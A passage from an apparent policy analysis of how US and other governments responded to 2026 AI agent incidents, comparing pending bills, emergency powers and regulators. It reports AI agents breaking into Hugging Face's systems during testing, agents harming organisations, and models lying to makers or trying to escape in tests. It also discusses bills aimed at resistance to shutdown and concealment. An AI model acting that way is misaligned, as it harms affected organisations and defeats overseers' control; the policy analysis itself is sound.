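The force can coordinate agencies and make recommendations, but it can't write binding rules for companies. Membership may create a conflict for Ferguson, who is supposed to help keep America ahead in AI while his commission investigates the leading American developers. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss him over how he handles either role.

Clayton soon went further than the Accord. On 17 October he said the force was considering compulsory incident reports, because the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat". Such reports would at least let officials learn of incidents that a developer would rather not announce. Clayton also said officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and prevent a repeat, and he rejected the idea that a company escapes blame when its agent acts on its own.

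A memorandum of 13 October set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in the Justice Department. It coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, with particular attention to foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraud. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it also takes over the work of a task force that the department announced in January to challenge state AI laws. The same officials will therefore help punish misuse of AI and oppose some of the states' attempts to regulate it.

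### The federal testing centre

The US government already had a small body that could assess AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Biden's administration created it inside the Commerce Department. It can't block a release or require a company to submit a model, so it is not a regulator. Its value depends on whether companies cooperate and whether officials and the public can trust its results.

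CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and less than Congress gives the Chemical Safety Board. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

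The centre's workload is growing while it has vacant posts and missing publications, though these can have innocent explanations at a new agency. Testing an agent often takes more work than testing an ordinary chatbot, because the tester has to examine everything the agent did as well as the result. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which nobody would notice from the booking. No standard way to test for this exists yet, even in simple cases. With $10 million, the centre would struggle to develop one while also examining each new model.

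Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften unwelcome findings. Others think the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a president who follows a testing body more closely also has more opportunity to influence it. The centre has stopped publishing its results, which makes such influence harder to detect.

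The June executive order had given the NSA the main responsibility for deciding which models' hacking abilities count as dangerous, and made the centre's parent institute one of several bodies to be consulted. That makes sense for secret methods of attack. But the NSA's tests are classified, and it has no special role in judging other harms, such as an agent giving police false information.

### State laws, and the attempt to stop them

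The administration had tried to restrict state AI laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a spending bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

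In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation could displace a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a civil liberties group, objects that neither the president nor the FTC has that power. The objection is strong because displacing a state law normally requires an act of Congress or an agency using authority that Congress gave it.

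But the administration could influence state legislators without winning in court. In February, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring it back.

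Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May. xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the original in court, but no judge had ruled yet. It's hard to know how much the lawsuit mattered, because businesses had been lobbying against the original law since 2024.

Other states went ahead with AI laws. Illinois now requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California passed laws that will set up a state process for validating AI auditors. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. The law firm Crowell & Moring credits the recent breaches with helping to prompt state laws on audits, safety plans and incident reports. But states were already legislating on AI before the summer's incidents. The trade group that opposed Connecticut's law had counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills, so not every 2026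 law can be attributed to the incidents.

Technology companies say that differing state rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group, pointed to online safety laws that require websites to check people's ages but limit the personal data they can keep to do it. This is a fair argument for one national law, but a weaker one for blocking state laws while no national law exists.

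### Investigation abroad

Other governments mostly began by gathering information. Australia opened an inquiry into a breach of the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The European Commission requested information from AI developers. It has a firmer legal basis for doing this than American officials do, because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets it demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models and fine those that refuse.

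Britain has a much better-funded testing institute than the United States, but it has no law for frontier models. A 7 September government update on AI listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator.

### The election and the November outages

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and they will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December the Democrats had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills, which the new Senate leadership has promised to address, rather than runaway agents.

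A series of computer failures that began a week after the election affected far more people than any of the summer's intrusions. Microsoft's email went down around the world. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA had problems over the next few days.

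Companies and officials blamed faulty updates, software bugs and old equipment, and Clayton said there had been no cyberattack. But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). Senator Mark Warner's explanation was that AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to repair many at once, and that hurried repairs can break things. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026).

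The costliest of these events is therefore the one in which AI's role is least certain. If Warner is right, AI contributed without any model escaping control, and a law about dangerous agents would have done little to prevent the event. The United States also lacked the obvious body to investigate AI's role, because the administration had dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly, through contacts in industry and government. The caucus can spread information, but it can't replace investigators with the power to demand logs.

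### Why Congress passed no law

By early December, the United States had taken some of the steps that earlier crises would suggest, in the expected order. Executive actions and voluntary commitments came first, and some states passed laws, but Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

| Government act | Date | What it compelled AI companies to do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on early access | 2 June | Nothing |
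| Export controls on Anthropic | 12 to 30 June | Keep two models from foreigners |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Nothing enforceable |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | Answer any formal demand for documents |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Nothing |
| Justice Department task force | 13 October | Nothing beyond existing law |
| Illinois and California laws | 2026 | Illinois requires safety audits; California will validate auditors |
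| Federal law on frontier models | None | Nothing |

The simplest explanation is that the harm was too small. The summer's intrusions caused no known deaths, and most of their victims were organisations. Congress had not passed a general data-security law even after the much larger Equifax breach. The November outages stranded travellers, but nobody could show that an AI system had caused them. None of these events presented legislators with victims like the children killed by Elixir Sulfanilamide.

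Others would say that opponents blocked a law the public already wanted. Most American voters think the government isn't taking AI's risks seriously enough and want new rules, according to a Reuters poll published in October. The Republican Congress declined to restrict the technology, and Trump repeatedly dismissed calls for compulsory rules. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes Congress as divided and heavily lobbied by large technology companies. The Utah bill is the best evidence for this view, because it failed in a Republican state after a Republican White House objected. But it failed in February, before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it can't show what the same legislators would have done afterward.

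The two explanations overlap. A president can dismiss calls for regulation more easily when nobody has died, and in August 1962 the drug industry's allies gave way once people had seen what thalidomide did. The states' laws don't cleanly separate the explanations either. Some legislatures showed by passing them that they thought the known risks serious enough to act on, but they were already passing AI laws before the intrusions.

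It may also be too early to expect a law. By 2 December, 139 days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Presidents signed laws faster than that after thalidomide and the September 11 attacks, but the laws that followed the Exxon Valdez spill and the failure of Lehman Brothers took well over a year. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier models, only on 23 July, and Congress was out of session for the weeks before the election.

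The new Congress will make it easier to tell which explanation is better. Democratic leaders will control the committees and decide which bills reach a vote, though some incoming committee heads are already resisting a special AI panel that would take work from them. If AI safety bills still stall, the opposition of the old Republican majority can't have been the main obstacle. If Congress passes one and Trump vetoes it, supporters will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to support the override.

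## The regulators and emergency powers proposed for AI

Every AI bill pending in Congress will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Legislators could still use the bills as drafts after a disaster. At least one, the bill for an AI "kill switch", was written before the public knew of the summer's intrusions. Its draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

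### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. They then reworked it into the FRONTIER Act. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the two introduced it the next day. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the act to June, probably a confusion with the draft.

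The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who develops such a model must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. The largest developers must also hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan is good enough.

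The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed to it by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

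The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

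On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, but not the full text. The revision would let states keep stricter laws, and it would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, had concerns about the June draft but called the July bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection. An employee could still report a danger to the government in confidence, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from dismissing them for it.

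### The other proposals

On 16 October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill. According to AFP, the government could block a model's release or use before anyone had died, but only if a judge approved and the model posed an immediate threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, adds that an evaluator who saw such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington.

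Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their kill-switch bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems or cut off particular users, and after an incident the homeland security secretary could order them to do either (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop a rogue model (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

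Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require a review of powerful AI models before any danger appeared. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to these models before release and generally follow its recommendations.

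Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. Work on advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison.

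Representative Ro Khanna, who supports that ban, has also called for an independent agency modelled on the nuclear regulator. Crowell & Moring report that he plans a separate bill to prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing of models.

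The administration has considered an industry body instead. Claims Journal reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), much as FINRA, the industry body for stockbrokers, does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July. It would be funded by the industry, and technical experts would review models.

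| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | Judge's approval first? | Who pays the evaluators | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | Developers | July text overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports; November revision keeps stricter ones |
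| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, through a court | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes | Developers may, if the evaluator stays independent | Overrides some state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident with at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or resistance to shutdown, concealment or loss of control | No | No outside evaluators | No override |
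| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce rules | Planned release of a powerful model | No | Government does the review | No override reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet-level agency | Advanced development, or superintelligence | No; the act itself imposes the pause | Agency monitors models | Not in the sponsors' summary |
| Treasury and Hassabis plans | Industry-backed body under federal oversight | Undecided | Undecided | Industry, under Hassabis's plan | Undecided |

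### How much danger should justify an order

One reason to set a high threshold for using an emergency power is that stopping a widely used model can do harm, for instance if a hospital relies on it. A high threshold also makes it harder for officials to use the power to punish a company they dislike. Courts, regulators and ordinary criminal law can deal with smaller harms. Companies are also more likely to accept a strong power if the government can rarely use it.

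Those who favour a low threshold can answer that officials will rarely be able to show in advance that a model endangers more than 50 people. If officials could act on small failures, such as the one that preceded Three Mile Island, they would have a chance to intervene before a large one. A low threshold need not lead to drastic orders, because the kill-switch bill requires a proportionate response and lets the secretary suspend a single account.

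The kill-switch bill sets lower numerical thresholds than the other two, but in one respect it is harder to use, because an incident must already have happened. The FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a model that was about to help someone make a biological weapon, whereas under the kill-switch bill they might have to wait for the attack, unless the model had also escaped control or hidden something.

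However, its definition of lost control is very broad. It includes a system that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that might cover the incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted. It might not cover the much more serious intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could argue that its agents were being tested. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's computers. Congress could settle this by exempting tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment.

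The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but doesn't say how likely the catastrophe must be. Suppose officials think a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people next month. That is 100 expected deaths, yet a court could reasonably rule either way on whether the risk is imminent and material. Specifying how officials should weigh probability against scale would probably help more than debating whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or ten.

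### Whether a judge should approve the order

Anthropic experienced a halt imposed without a judge's approval under the export controls in June. Requiring such approval would force the government to assemble its evidence before it shut down a product. Approval need not take long, because American judges can issue emergency orders within hours. Salazar's first drilling halt also shows what can go wrong when nobody outside the department checks an order before it takes effect.

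In the first hours of an attack, officials may have only fragments of evidence, some of it secret. A judge's one-day delay could do far more damage than a one-day halt imposed wrongly. And if Posner and Vermeule are right that judges defer in emergencies, a judge's approval may only make a weak case look stronger than it is. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, AFP reports.

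The FRONTIER Act goes too far in the other direction. Except for claims that the law is unconstitutional, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, it might never get ordinary review. The June controls lasted 18 days, and an order of that length would get no ordinary review. The hearing is a weaker check than a court because the secretary decides the outcome.

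A better arrangement would let the secretary act immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days. That would protect the public during the most dangerous hours and make officials defend their evidence before the halt does most of its damage to the company.

Both drafts would also restrict the government's ability to improvise a halt to a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except by the means in the Act. This would give companies some certainty, but an administration could try to avoid the clause by citing a smaller danger or a different reason. Anthropic's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, would make the Commerce Department the only agency that could order a company to stop releasing a model, so no other agency could do so if Commerce refused.

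### One national rule or stricter state rules

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill would avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". Companies train one model for the whole country, so it makes little sense for 50 states to specify how to test it. At the December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said states could even define AI products differently. His group estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, almost all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

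States have passed AI laws, but Congress has not. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names statutes in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the July bill. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and that courts could then resolve any direct conflicts.

The July bill did let state attorneys general sue companies that broke its rules on reporting and evaluation. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. An administration could therefore delay a strong state case by bringing a weak federal one. Only the federal attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

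The bill's ban on state rules also covered AI developers of any size, while most of its own duties applied only to large ones. A state could have been unable to require safety audits from a smaller company that the federal law also exempted. The November revision should remove this problem. A federal minimum is also safer if a later administration cuts back the federal regulator, as happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

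As another compromise, the June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, with the ban then ending unless Congress renewed it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, still objected in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But an end date makes more sense here than for a safety rule. Companies would want the ban renewed and could afford to lobby for it, so Congress could demand evidence that the federal regulator was working before agreeing.

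### A public agency or an industry-funded body

Testing advanced models takes expensive computers and people whom AI companies pay very well. An industry-funded body could afford both without waiting for Congress, unlike the government's small testing centre. It could also update its tests as quickly as the models change. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised Hassabis's plan, which suggests that companies might cooperate with it.

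Their support is also a reason for caution, because the body would judge their products. The SEC can check FINRA's decisions because it knows securities, but it has no comparable experience with biological weapons or rogue software. Gottheimer adds that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer chooses its own evaluator from those the government has licensed, so an evaluator known for being strict might get few customers. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing the licence to counter this. But it also protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful. It would be better for the regulator to collect a fee from every large developer and assign the evaluators itself.

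Khanna's nuclear comparison suggests a stronger public agency. A company that wants a reactor licence has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the reactor is safe, so the commission can refuse the licence without proving that the reactor is dangerous. This suits a technology whose failure could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Congress also created the commission in 1974 to take over regulation from an agency that promoted nuclear power. Japan separated regulation from promotion only after Fukushima.

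Critics reply that the commission authorised no new power reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Slow reviews and changing requirements made reactors more expensive, which discouraged companies from trying better designs. Meanwhile, air pollution from coal plants killed far more people than American nuclear power did. If AI could speed up medical research, a similar delay might also cause deaths that nobody would count.

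Regulation probably raised the cost of reactors, but it wasn't the only cause of the decline. Utilities had cancelled many orders before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive. South Korea also licensed its reactors, yet kept building them. The objection is still a good argument against copying the procedure, because a review that takes years can't work for models that companies replace within months.

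Gottheimer's bill avoids this by giving the NSA 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model. The 1938 drug law set a similar deadline, which Frances Kelsey had to work around in the thalidomide case. Automatic approval protects companies from a slow regulator, but an overworked NSA might run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

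### Emergency powers in Europe and China

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate a powerful general-purpose model and ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval, though the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. It also doesn't have to show that a set number of people are in danger.

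China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. Those rules deal largely with the content a service may provide to the public. The Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities, with the central government's approval, to restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency. Chinese officials can therefore act against a much wider range of dangers than American officials could under the FRONTIER Act. But they face little independent scrutiny, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

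The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders go further than the European and Chinese rules because they cover development and internal use. The European act mostly exempts research and testing before release, and China's generative AI rules don't apply to systems that a company hasn't offered to the public. A power limited to released products would be poorly suited to an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion.

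### What earlier regulators suggest about the drafts

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would avoid most of the faults in Salazar's first drilling halt. The secretary would have to give evidence and state both an end date and the conditions for lifting the order, and could limit it to particular uses. The kill-switch bill requires the order to be proportionate but sets no end date or conditions for lifting it.

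The July bill provided much weaker funding. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, and it gave the new regulator no other money. Another critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the text mentions an under secretary for AI security but provides no staff, and still gives that official only 180 days to write three sets of rules. The planned Office of AI Security would help only if Congress also funded it. The kill-switch bill gives the work to an existing cybersecurity agency, but allows it just 90 days to write the first rules.

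Neither bill would make the regulator independent. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary without the Senate's consent and could ignore the under secretary's advice on emergency orders. The secretary must also promote American business, a conflict of interest like the one in Japan's industry ministry. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commission might not be much better protected from the president, but Congress could at least make it visible when the secretary fails to act. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to warn the secretary of an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours, but the secretary has no duty to answer. Requiring the secretary to reply in writing within a day or two, with a copy to Congress, would add very little work.

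The kill-switch bill would give the government clearly better investigative powers than the FRONTIER Act. It would let officials issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and inspect a company's premises to check that it had complied. The FRONTIER Act would give the government access to evaluators' reports and supporting records, but no subpoena power. Neither bill would require companies to keep full records of what their AI agents do before anything goes wrong. The kill-switch bill would require them to preserve such data only after an order, and a company may have deleted it by then.

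The FRONTIER Act has no end date, which is sensible for a safety law, and it requires regular reviews of the rules. But one of those reviews can only loosen the law. Every two years, the under secretary must consider whether to raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers, but has no authority to lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

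## How governments would probably respond to a major AI-caused harm

Many supporters of AI regulation expect that a disaster would get one of these bills through Congress. They call such an event a warning shot, meaning an AI-caused harm short of catastrophe that alerts people to larger risks. Others who share their fears think a warning shot would achieve little or make things worse.

### The dispute over warning shots

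People who expect a warning shot to make governments act think the main obstacle is that AI risk is abstract. They argue that politicians and voters struggle to take seriously a danger they have seen only in films, and that a real disaster would make it concrete for all of them at once. They often cite the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. Within five months, governments had agreed two binding treaties, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it.

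But Chernobyl's fallout had an obvious source and crossed borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had staff who could draft treaties, and included the Soviet Union as a member. AI has no comparable body. Even a much greater shock can fail to produce an agreement. After the atomic bombings of 1945, governments seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead.

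Sceptics expect that people would dispute what an AI disaster meant and have no remedy ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, argue this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Both have since happened in tests, and hardly anyone reacted. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory did not lead most countries to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

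Some campaigners for a pause in AI development add that people recognise a warning only if they already know what it would look like. Otherwise, they argue, people hear several competing explanations, lose interest, and feel less alarmed the next time.

A disaster could also lead governments to take the wrong action. The United States invaded Iraq 18 months after the September 11 attacks, which Iraq had not carried out. Some American officials already wanted to remove Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the same example more hopefully, to show how prepared politicians could turn a minor disaster caused by a simple AI into a ban on superintelligence. In both cases, people attach an old proposal to a new problem, as Kingdon described, and whether the result is a mistake depends on the proposal.

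Others fear that governments would regulate too much. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal, warned that a large AI disaster could set back AI as reactor accidents set back nuclear power. It cites an analysis linking the Three Mile Island accident to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure probably overstates the accident's effect, since American utilities were already cancelling orders, but public support for nuclear power did drop.

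A last group thinks governments can act without a disaster. The American and British governments began work on atomic bombs before anyone had seen one explode, because they understood what one could do. The group argues that politicians who understood that AI might kill them too would treat it as seriously as a possible war. Lost jobs could also turn voters against AI without any accident. This view has more evidence behind it than its critics admit. The European Union passed its AI Act without a disaster, American states have passed many AI laws, and the export controls of June 2026 came before any publicly reported harm. But the nuclear comparison also weakens the group's case, because those governments responded to the danger by racing to build the bomb.

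The sceptics have the best evidence on whether any single event will lead to policy change. The 85-country comparison found no sign that countries with worse disasters changed their policies more. But the sceptics mostly describe an unprepared public and unprepared officials, and both can become better prepared before a disaster happens.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The cause of an AI disaster may be unusually hard to establish. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, engineers traced it to probable damage in particular wires. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that nobody can trace an AI failure this way, because developers train a model without designing its inner workings. Regulators can often act without such an explanation. They can restrict a model once they know it was involved in the harm, just as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX on evidence that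 two flights had behaved alike. Legislators need an explanation that points to a remedy, so an unclear cause probably delays a law much more than a regulator's first order. But if the developer kept no logs, officials may be unable to show even that an AI system was involved, as the argument over the November outages suggests.

Officials also can't recall every AI model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. The FDA ended most of the danger from Elixir Sulfanilamide by recovering nearly all of it, but recovering the same share of an open model's copies would achieve almost nothing, because people could copy the rest again. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this copying problem. A halt can still work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. With an open model, officials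 would have to rely on data centres and websites to stop hosting it, and on hospitals, banks and other likely targets to protect themselves.

A handful of companies hold most of the expertise, which speeds up a government's immediate response but slows down the creation of a new regulator. A government can reach most of the American frontier developers with a few phone calls, and in June one letter was enough to cut off every customer's access to two models. But an investigator or a new regulator would need people who understand the models, and most of those people work for the companies under investigation. In the early nuclear industry, by contrast, governments employed many of the leading experts.

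Governments also think they are in a race. According to Hatz, scholars mostly avoid the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because it has so many civilian uses, but officials can still act as if they were in one. Oil companies could argue in 2010 that a drilling halt cost jobs. AI companies can argue that a halt would help China, an argument that was much weaker for makers of medicines or airliners. The sense of being in a race makes a long halt less likely and makes a government more likely to respond to a disaster by wanting more AI.

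Finally, AI companies replace their models within months, while legislatures often need more than a year to pass a law after a crisis. A law that described the dangerous system in detail could be out of date when the president signed it, so legislators would have to define duties broadly and let a regulator set the details. The speed of AI development could also help reformers, because a second incident might well occur before Congress had finished responding to the first. Opportunities to legislate seem to arise more often when similar events accumulate.

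### An invented case: hospitals in 2027

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 computer systems begin to fail in hospitals in several American states. Staff lose access to records and some equipment, and ambulances have to take patients elsewhere. Sixty people die, losses reach $4 billion, and there are signs that an AI system played a part. All estimates for this invented case are the author's.

In the first days, the failures would probably look unrelated. One hospital would suspect a faulty update, and another would suspect a power problem. People would also argue about how many deaths the failures had caused, because many of the patients were already seriously ill.

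The first binding federal order would probably suspend rules rather than restrict the AI system. Once the president and the health secretary have declared emergencies, the secretary can waive some federal requirements so that hospitals can transfer patients and treat them in places not normally used for care. Restricting the AI system would take longer. The toll would exceed the thresholds in the bills pending in 2026, but those bills were not law. The Commerce Department could use export controls again, although they are poorly suited to a failure inside American hospitals. Officials would also press the developer to suspend the model, and the developer might do so before they finished writing an order.

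| Step | Earlier cases | Author's estimate for the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| First binding order | 0 to 18 days in eight of ten crises | 1 to 3 days to waive hospital rules; 3 to 21 days to restrict an AI model |
| Inquiry | About a month for the NTSB's first facts; 5 to 28 months for final reports | 1 to 3 months for first facts; 9 to 24 months for a final report |
| Federal law on frontier AI | 69 to 674 days, in the seven crises that led to a main law | 4 to 22 months, if Congress passes one |
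| Regulator at work | 159 to 1,039 days, in the four crises that led to a new body | 7 to 34 months, if the law creates one |

The inquiry would start slowly because no existing body is responsible for investigating harm caused by AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board has no members, and the Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents. The president could appoint a commission within about two weeks, as Carter did after the Three Mile Island accident, but it would need subpoena power from Congress and staff who could read an AI developer's logs. Congressional committees could hold hearings sooner. These would produce useful testimony, but if several committees competed, they would also produce differing accounts of the cause.

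A law that took 474 days, the median in the earlier table of response times, would arrive on 17 June 2028, during a presidential election campaign. One that took as long as Dodd-Frank, which is at the slow end of the historical range, would arrive on 3 January 2029, the day the sitting Congress ends and its unfinished bills lapse.

A new AI regulator would probably take over its duties about 7 to 34 months after the harm. The new bodies created after September 11, the failure of Lehman Brothers and Fukushima did so between 84 and 365 days after the law passed, and the estimate adds those intervals to the range for passing an AI law. The regulator might then need another year to bring its first enforcement case, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did. An existing agency could start earlier if Congress gave it the work, but it might neglect its older duties.

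### Three conditions that would change the outcome

The chance that Congress passes a law depends heavily on whether the cause is clear, where the developer is based, and whether the president and Congress agree. The table gives the author's estimated chance that a law binding American frontier developers passes by 3 January 2029.

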